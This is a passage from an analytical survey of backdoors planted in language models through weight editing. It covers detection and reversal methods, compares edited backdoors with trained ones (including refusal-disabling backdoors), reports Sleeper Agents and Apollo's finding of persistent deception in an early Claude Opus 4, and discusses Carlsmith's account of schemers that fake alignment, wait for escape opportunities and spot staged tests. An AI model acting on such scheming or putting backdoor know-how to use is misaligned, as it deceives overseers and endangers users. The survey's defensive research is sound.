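Each row is now a mixture of the edited keys. Decomposing this matrix recovers the space the keys span, but not the individual keys. To identify the subjects, Sun and colleagues run each candidate from a list through the original model in a generic sentence and measure how much of its key lies in that space. The candidates with the highest scores are the likely subjects.

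Their second step compares how uncertain the two models are about the next word. An edit makes the model extremely confident in the planted answer, so the edited prompt is probably the one whose uncertainty falls most relative to the uncertainty that remains. On CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct, they report recovering over 99% of the subjects, and recovering prompts with a semantic similarity of 88% to the true ones.

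These rates depend on the investigator having both sets of weights, knowing the editing method and its settings, and having a candidate list that contains the right answer. Sun and colleagues also assume access to $C$, but prove that the method tolerates some error in it. Anyone with the original model can estimate $C$ from ordinary text.

For a backdoor, the candidates would be possible triggers. If the trigger is a single token, a defender could test every token in the model's vocabulary, about 50,000 for GPT-J, with one short run each. There are far too many possible phrases to test this way. Recovery could also be less accurate than for facts. Sun and colleagues found that a subject's key hardly changes between sentence templates, whereas a trigger's key varies with its context.

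The formula still applies to BadEdit. Both halves of its edit are MEMIT updates, and in the lowest edited layer the keys stay the same from batch to batch because the layers beneath are unedited. The rows of that layer's total update therefore lie in the span of the triggered and clean keys. MEGen's edit should be easier to read because all its examples share one key.

A defender could also look for the direction that SteerEdit writes into the weights. Yin and colleagues compute this direction from the difference between the model's average internal states on harmless and harmful prompts. The defender could compute it independently and compare it with the column vector of the weight change. A close match would suggest what the edit is for, even if the trigger remained unknown.

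Correcting a fact with ROME leaves the same kind of trace as a backdoor, so an edit by itself is not evidence of an attack. The comparison is also harder if the attacker's upload is openly a fine-tuned model, because the difference then combines the edit with thousands of small training changes. The edit might still stand out by its size, but clean recovery of the keys would no longer be guaranteed.

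### Searching the edited matrix by itself

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* examines what a defender can do without the original version of the edited matrix. The method relies on the planted change being large compared with what the matrix already contained. If it is, the change should appear among the largest components of the edited matrix, and the defender doesn't need to subtract the original to find it.

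After a ROME edit to GPT2-XL, the largest piece of the edited matrix closely matches the planted change, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity is 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3, where the edit is spread over several of the largest pieces. The measure tends to give high scores because it takes the best match between rows of the two matrices.

Removing the largest pieces should then remove the edit. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* reports results for 310 separate ROME edits, scored by the next token. The number in brackets is how many pieces were removed to get the best result for that model.

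| Model | Original answer restored, one piece removed | Original answer restored, best setting | Planted answer remains, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87.1% | 94.5% (11) | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% (14) | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% (15) | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9% | 62.9% (13) | 26.1% |

A defender wouldn't know the best number in advance, but neighbouring settings gave similar results. The bigger problem is that removing the planted answer is easier than restoring the old one. In the two-dimensional example, the edited matrix has one piece of size about 3 and another of size about 1. Deleting the larger piece makes the trigger return roughly $(1,0)$. This removes the planted value $(1,3)$ but doesn't restore the original value $(1,1)$, because part of the original content is deleted along with the edit.

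The measured loss of general ability is small. Edited copies of Llama 3 performed about as well on six language tasks after the removal of 15 pieces as before, and their scores varied less. That comparison starts from the edited model, so it can't rule out a loss relative to the original. On prompts about the edited facts, the repair brought predictions closer to the original model's, with the divergence falling from 11.6 to 0.2 in GPT-J but only from 9.0 to 1.5 in Qwen2.5.

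Other editing methods leave weaker traces. The best restoration rates for single MEMIT edits were 55% on Qwen2.5 and 75% on Mistral-7B. With AlphaEdit, the best result on Llama 3 was 64%, and it required removing 2,162 pieces, more than half the matrix's total. The test of general ability covered only ROME edits with 15 pieces removed, so its reassuring result doesn't extend to repairs that remove far more.

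The same principle can be used to test whether a matrix has been edited. Removing its largest pieces should change an edited model's output more than a clean model's, even on unrelated text. Across 16 settings, which ranged from removing no pieces to removing 15, the edited GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 different continuations per Wikipedia passage, compared with 1.37 for the unedited model. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.84 and 1.36.

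These averages show a difference but not the rate of false alarms, which a defender would need to know before screening thousands of uploads. They do put an upper limit on the harm of repairing a clean model by mistake. An average of 1.37 means that the five-token continuation changed for at most 37 of the 100 passages.

A second sign of a ROME edit is that the rows of the edited matrix become much more alike, but this depends on the model family. In the GPT models, an edit pushes more than 80% of the rows in the same direction. For one group of facts in GPT2-XL, the average similarity between rows rose more than 175-fold. In Llama 3, about half of the rows move in each of two opposite directions, and this sign is absent.

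### Reading the planted answer from the weights

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* also trains a model to name the planted answer, which is more useful than knowing only that a matrix was edited. The training set is 600 edited matrices with known answers. The researchers insert each matrix into the model, give it the same meaningless input every time, and adjust other weights until the model outputs that matrix's planted answer.

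On new ROME edits, the trained reader gave the right answer in 99% of cases for GPT2-XL, 98% for GPT-J, 96% for Llama 3 and 91% for Qwen2.5. On kinds of facts absent from its training, its accuracy was between 87% and nearly 100%. Its accuracy was 91% on MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5, 66% on MEMIT edits to Mistral, and under 3% on AlphaEdit edits.

The reader can be used to examine a suspicious model without the original matrix, but somebody needs that matrix to prepare the 600 training edits. If the defender has it, subtracting it from the suspicious model's matrix is simpler and probably more reliable. The reader is more useful when one group prepares it for a popular model and others use it.

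It also recovers the answer but not the trigger. The answer alone would reveal a good deal about an attack that always writes "Negative". But when a backdoor turns off refusals, the output is an internal direction or a range of agreeable phrases, which is quite different from the names and places in the training edits.

### Checking suspected inputs

A third approach examines how the model processes a particular input. In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to separate edited facts from facts the model learned in pretraining. The classifier uses the model's internal state at the last token and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. The signal is again overconfidence, since the model tends to assign higher probabilities to edited facts than to others.

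With only 126 training examples, the classifier reached an F1 score of 91 to 98 on ROME edits and 74 to 89 on MEMIT edits. F1 combines the share of edited facts that the classifier finds with the share of facts it flags that were in fact edited. On a model without edits it scored about 50, the same as guessing. A classifier trained on edits to a base model worked about equally well on edits to an instruction-tuned version of the same model, so the defender doesn't need examples of known edits from the suspect model.

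The defender needs to know the editing method and which facts to check. To find a backdoor, the defender must already have the trigger on a list of candidates, because the model's confidence stays normal when the trigger is absent. False alarms are a serious problem when that list is long. If the test sets were balanced, as the training sets were, the classifier's precision and recall for ROME imply that it wrongly flags between 1.4% and 8.7% of unedited facts. At those rates, a search through 10,000 candidates that included one real trigger would give about 140 to 870 false alarms. Youssef and colleagues left to future work the question of whether a model contains any edit at all.

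All three detection studies tested factual edits, so their success rates may not apply to backdoors. The evidence is most relevant to backdoors that use ROME's or MEMIT's update unchanged, such as DualEdit and MEGen. It is weaker for detection methods that rely on the content of the edited association, as the trained reader and the confidence classifier do.

### Small effects from large changes

A single ordinary ROME edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity by at most 8% in experiments by Yang, Sun and colleagues. In the same model, such an edit can become the largest component of the matrix it changes. An inspector might therefore miss the edit when testing the model on ordinary text, but would find it at once by decomposing the edited matrix.

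Both can be true because of how the update is calculated. Of all the changes that make one key return a given value, the unweighted edit changes the weights least. The edit weighted by $C$ disturbs ordinary text less, but it must change the weights at least as much. In the two-dimensional example, weighting increases the size of the weight change from 1.41 to 1.98.

With this kind of edit, limiting the damage to behaviour therefore tends to leave a larger trace in the weights. A small drop in benchmark scores is evidence that the hidden policy does little harm when its trigger is absent, but the policy may still be easy to find, especially for someone who still has the original model.

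## Edited backdoors compared with trained ones

Many edited backdoors do little measurable damage to a model, but that may be true of backdoors in general, however they are inserted. Testing this requires comparing edited backdoors with ones trained into the same model, and with a control that had similar training without the trigger. The BadEdit experiments lacked that control. Work from 2026 fills part of this gap.

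### SteerEdit against fine-tuning

Yin and colleagues compared SteerEdit with a backdoor that they installed by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. These are the percentages of harmful requests that succeeded on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Prompts | Unedited, trigger | Fine-tuned, trigger | SteerEdit, trigger | Unedited, no trigger | Fine-tuned, no trigger | SteerEdit, no trigger |
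|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 5.9 | 51.6 | 45.7 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| Misuse | 11.1 | 73.9 | 67.3 | 11.1 | 3.4 | 13.1 |
| DNA | 21.0 | 35.3 | 58.9 | 18.4 | 7.0 | 19.6 |
| DAN | 42.6 | 44.3 | 72.1 | 41.3 | 19.8 | 42.7 |

On this model, training worked better on two collections and editing on the other two. Across all three models tested, SteerEdit had the higher success rate in nine of twelve comparisons. In all twelve, the fine-tuned models complied less often without the trigger than the edited ones did.

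Fine-tuning moved the models further from the originals than editing did, so the fine-tuned models' low compliance without the trigger is not clearly an advantage. Averaged over the twelve comparisons, untriggered compliance changed by 11.9 percentage points after fine-tuning and by 2.5 after SteerEdit. Fine-tuning probably taught the models to refuse more in general, as well as to make an exception for the trigger. In the DAN row, with the trigger, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 complied about as often as the unedited model, so the trigger did little more than cancel the extra refusals.

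Fine-tuning also lowered general performance. The fine-tuned models kept between 81% and 92% of their average score on AlpacaEval, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, while models edited with SteerEdit kept at least 97%. Fine-tuning lowered Llama-3-8B's GSM8K score from 74.6% to 48.8%. Two other editing methods did worse than fine-tuning on at least one model. JailbreakEdit kept about 70% of the average score on all three models, and DualEdit kept 86.2% on Qwen2.5, compared with 92.2% for fine-tuning. The editing methods therefore differed more from each other than a good edit differed from a trained backdoor.

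Yin and colleagues attribute the baselines' losses to a lack of constraints protecting ordinary tasks. They didn't fine-tune a model on clean data for comparison, so the backdoor may not have caused the fine-tuned models' losses.

### Clean fine-tuning as the control

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) did include this control in a large set of experiments described on the forum LessWrong. They compared each poisoned model with a version fine-tuned on unpoisoned data. They used six models: Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, Gemma-3 with 12 billion, OLMo-3 with 7 billion and Qwen3 with 4 billion. The backdoors either turned off refusals or steered the sentiment of the model's text.

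On Winogrande, HellaSwag and ARC, which test common sense and science knowledge, most differences in accuracy were close to zero. On TruthfulQA, they ranged from about −7.5 to +10 points for both kinds of backdoor. Even a ten-point gain is a change in behaviour without the trigger. Hughes and colleagues conclude that this simple kind of training doesn't confine its effects to triggered inputs.

Random variation in which questions were asked can't easily explain the largest of these changes. If the test used all 817 TruthfulQA questions, the standard error from this source would be at most about 2.5 points for the difference between two models. Randomness in training could add to that error, and measuring how much would require repeating the clean fine-tuning.

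The models also became easier to jailbreak in general, a second side effect that accuracy doesn't measure. When Hughes and colleagues attached thousands of other tokens to harmful requests, many of those tokens worked as well as the planted trigger. On Qwen3 4B, the planted trigger ranked only around the middle of the tokens by effectiveness. Yang and colleagues had also noticed this side effect in models with edited backdoors.

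So a trained backdoor can barely lower multiple-choice scores once the control removes the effect of fine-tuning itself. This fits BadEdit's own results, which suggest that narrow fine-tuning caused much of the damage there. It doesn't show what caused the 26-point arithmetic loss on Llama-3, because none of the four benchmarks tests arithmetic.

### Two routes from the same starting model

Wang and colleagues offer a closer comparison of the two methods. They took networks already trained on clean data, then added a backdoor to one copy of each by further training on poisoned data and to another by having GPT-6 Astra rewrite the weights. The networks were a small language model that sorts news items, a classifier for handwritten digits, and an 18-layer network that recognises objects in photographs. The table gives their accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

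| Network | Before | After poisoned training | After direct edit | Weights changed by the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 94.99 | 95.19 | 94.99 | 6 |
| Image network | 91.96 | 90.67 | 90.53 | 83,407 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, all weights fine-tuned | 94.79 | 94.02 | 94.50 | 119,300 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, lighter fine-tuning | 95.35 | 94.86 | 95.16 | 564,740 |

All four edited backdoors worked on every triggered input, and the trained ones worked on at least 94.6%. Neither method lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points. On the language model, editing lowered accuracy at most about half as much as training did, but the difference between the two fully fine-tuned versions was fewer than 40 of 7,600 news items. On the image network, training lowered accuracy slightly less than editing did, a difference of 14 images out of 10,000.

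Even this comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the poisoned copies had an extra round of training and no copy had the same extra round on clean data. The digit classifier's accuracy rose by 0.2 points after poisoned training, which suggests that extra training affects the score by itself.

The false trigger rate followed much the same pattern. In the fully fine-tuned language model, 0.70% of news items from other categories received the target label even without a backdoor. The edit raised this rate to 0.95%, and poisoned training raised it to 1.25%. With the lighter fine-tuning, the edit caused the larger increase, from 0.28% to 0.48%, compared with 0.38% after poisoned training.

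Editing six of the digit classifier's roughly 235,000 weights inserted a backdoor without changing accuracy or the false trigger rate at the reported precision. The image network lost 1.43 points with a similar rule, possibly because photographs vary much more than digits and so share more features with the trigger.

Other language models, given the same network and the same rule, did far more damage. One editor's backdoor in the image network also worked every time, but accuracy fell to 69.47% and the false trigger rate rose to 24.41%. That edit changed only 29,769 weights, the fewest of any successful edit to this network. On the news task, two editors lowered accuracy by 14 and 19 points without producing a working backdoor. Each figure comes from a single returned model, so the figures don't show how often an editor would succeed.

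The image network therefore lost either 1.4 or 22.5 points from the same rule, depending on who wrote it. Each measured loss applies to one particular way of storing a policy, and the smallest loss achieved so far is only an upper limit on the loss that the policy makes unavoidable.

### Smaller losses in written answers

Liu and colleagues tested general ability more widely than Wang and colleagues did. Their 18 edits to three language models of 0.8 to 3 billion parameters raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 0.43% on average and raised accuracy on clean reviews by 0.29 points. The edits did slightly more harm on tasks with written answers, lowering scores for following instructions by 0.44 points and GSM8K scores by 0.91, or by 1.69 if an answer also had to be in the required format.

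Formatting explains most of SmolLM3-3B's loss on GSM8K. Its score fell by 2.41 points under strict scoring but by only 0.20 under lenient scoring, which accepts any correct number. In 80% of the answers newly marked wrong, the model reached the right number but left out a marker. Qwen3.5-0.8B lost 2.54 points even under lenient scoring. The largest single loss, 6.25 points, came from the only edit in a middle layer. That edit also changed its matrix far more than the other Qwen edits did.

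Some changes again didn't show up in the averages. About 46 predictions changed in each set of roughly 4,000 clean reviews from the domain that the editor hadn't seen, but accuracy in Llama-3.2-1B fell by only 0.09 points because new errors in one direction offset corrections in the other.

In the case with the fewest side effects, the editor rewired one hidden unit of Llama-3.2-1B. The backdoor worked on at least 99.8% of triggered reviews, errors on strings resembling the trigger rose by no more than 0.05 points, and nothing changed on clean reviews or GSM8K. Liu and colleagues didn't test a trained backdoor or a human-designed edit in the same models, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. The results do show that editing a backdoor into a language model with very little loss of performance doesn't require ROME's formula.

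### What the two methods store

An edit makes a certain label, opening phrase or internal direction more likely, and the model's existing abilities produce the rest of the behavior. Training could store something more elaborate, because gradient descent can change every layer at once. In the experiments above, however, the trained rule was also tied to a cue the experimenters had chosen.

Some evidence suggests that trained rules are broader than edited ones. Hughes and colleagues report that a model trained to call code "safe" when a trigger word is present also calls other things safe when that word appears. BadEdit's backdoor, by contrast, became much less reliable when the prompt asked for a different label word. The two results differ less than they seem to, because the answer was "safe" in both contexts that Hughes and colleagues describe, and the trained model may have learned only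 to produce that word.

Their refusal backdoors also worked on three collections of harmful requests that hadn't appeared in training. SteerEdit also works on new requests, since Yin and colleagues prepared it with requests from a separate dataset. A rule can therefore work across many requests without storing information about them, because the model already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

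Edited and trained backdoors may differ more in their internal traces than in their effects. SteerEdit writes a compliance direction into the weights. Hughes and colleagues measured the corresponding refusal direction in their trained models and found that, in most cases, its size at each layer closely followed that of the clean model. They suggest that the backdoor and the model's own anti-refusal direction are unrelated. Size alone can't establish this, because a trigger could still push the model's state along a direction whose size hasn't changed.

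Training also leaves a much less distinctive pattern in the weights. In Wang and colleagues' language model, full fine-tuning on poisoned data changed 99.84% of the weights, and fine-tuning on clean data changed more than 99.99%, so counting the changed weights can't distinguish a poisoned model from a clean one. Without the original model, Hughes and colleagues' best method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, by combining the model's refusal signal with a measure of how sharply each token interferes with the weights that produce refusals. Two gradient-based searches never found the trigger and found ordinary jailbreaks instead.

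### Trained policies that survive safety training

The best-known trained backdoors come from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). According to a 2025 survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave deceptively only when a trigger appeared. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which searches for the unwanted behaviour and penalises it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better.

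The BadEdit and MEGen papers tested survival only under training on clean data, which is an easier test. But survival is weak evidence that a policy involves reasoning, since BadEdit's rule involves no deliberation and still survives clean training. A trained model that stays dormant and then acts might be following a similar rule, or it might be working out whether the moment is right. To find out which, an experimenter would have to vary the evidence that the moment is right while keeping the familiar cue fixed.

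The same survey mentions behaviour that looks more like an ongoing plan. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes persisted in its deception when asked follow-up questions about it. To do this, a model must adapt its false account to each question. A stored link between a cue and the opening of a response wouldn't be enough, but a persistent internal shift combined with the model's ordinary conversational ability might be.

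### What a schemer has to pay for

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether a model might behave well in training in order to gain power later. He calls such a model a schemer. One argument against expecting schemers is that they need reasoning that other models don't.

A schemer has to work out that good behaviour in training serves its longer-term goal. It must then keep checking whether it has a real opportunity to escape or take control. If it also sabotages its developers' work, it has to plan the sabotage, avoid detection and keep its cover story consistent. Carlsmith treats sabotage as optional, because a schemer could wait and behave exactly like a model that only seeks reward.

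Most of this is extra computation, but Carlsmith notes that the extra reasoning may also need parameters of its own. He adds that a simpler goal could help offset this. Many different long-term goals could motivate scheming, so training could pick a very simple one, whereas a model that pursues the intended goal may need to represent something more complicated.

He estimates both sides with rough numbers. Suppose that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most

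$$\frac{0.01 \times 10^{12}}{10^4} = 10^6$$

parameters, or 0.0001% of the model. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty. What it might save is only the extra structure that turns a known concept into a goal, which Carlsmith suggests could be as little as 50 parameters.

To estimate the computation, he imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can perform up to 10,000 sequential steps. If deciding to behave well in training takes ten steps, the schemer loses 0.1% of the steps it could have used for the task. That is a thousand times the share of parameters in the first estimate, and he concludes that the burden of this reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal.

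Carlsmith calls the calculation initial and hazy, and it depends heavily on the assumed depth. With 120 layers and the same ten steps per layer, the share would be about 0.8%. It could also be much smaller if a model reasons in parallel with its task or remembers an earlier conclusion.

### What the editing results add

The editing results bear on how many parameters a hidden conditional policy might need. If it needed a large amount of dedicated structure, a rank-one change to one matrix shouldn't be able to store it. DualEdit's change to LLaMA-2-7B takes about 15,000 numbers to specify, and Liu and colleagues needed only one hidden unit for a simpler rule. Both are much smaller than the million parameters that Carlsmith generously allows for a concept.

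Edited backdoors are small because the edited value selects a behaviour that later layers can already produce. Carlsmith suggests that training may similarly be able to turn a concept the model already has into a goal by adding little more than a pointer to it. Edited backdoors support the general idea, but choosing a label or suppressing a refusal is far simpler than pursuing a goal over many tasks. An attacker's success in writing a rule also doesn't show that ordinary training would arrive at it.

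These results don't measure how much computation deliberation takes, because the attacker decides in advance what the model should do and why, and puts only the conclusion into the weights. The edited model doesn't weigh its present behaviour against a future benefit, and it doesn't need to plan beyond the current answer. The fact that these edits add no run-time computation is therefore not evidence that a schemer could reason without extra computation.

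The most serious reply is that a schemer might not have to repeat its reasoning either. Carlsmith points out that a model could store the conclusion "do well in training" in its parameters and reuse it instead of computing it each time. The editing results suggest that this could take very few parameters. But he adds that once the stored conclusion produces good behaviour, training might keep it and discard the goal that led to it. The model would then behave well out of habit and no longer scheme.

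The ability to recognise a real opportunity is harder to store in this way. A backdoor's trigger works because the attacker chooses a cue that rarely occurs and keeps it secret. A scheming model can't choose what a real opportunity will look like, and its developers can stage false ones to see how it reacts. Carlsmith compares its position to planning a crime in a surveillance state where the police keep setting traps and control much of the information people receive.

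Even literal cues are difficult to separate from their surroundings. Liu and colleagues' editor needed an average of almost four candidate versions per session, with feedback after each. In longer film reviews, the edits it had developed on short business reviews raised errors on strings resembling the trigger by 9 to 10 points. An attacker might tolerate these errors, but a schemer that must never be caught could not. A model with a 1% false trigger rate would have a 63% chance of acting at least once in 100 independent tests.

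A schemer could avoid most of this by waiting for an opportunity as easy to recognise as a rare string. Its policy would then be close to an edited backdoor, and would probably burden the model about as little. Carlsmith objects that such an opportunity may never come, or may come only after the model has spent a long time helping its developers build better safeguards.

People who expect scheming to be easy can answer that a sufficiently capable model would recognize staged opportunities with little effort. Carlsmith finds this less convincing for models only somewhat better than humans, especially when the developers have AI assistance too. The effort this recognition takes depends on the gap in ability between the model and its testers, which an experiment with a fixed trigger string doesn't vary.
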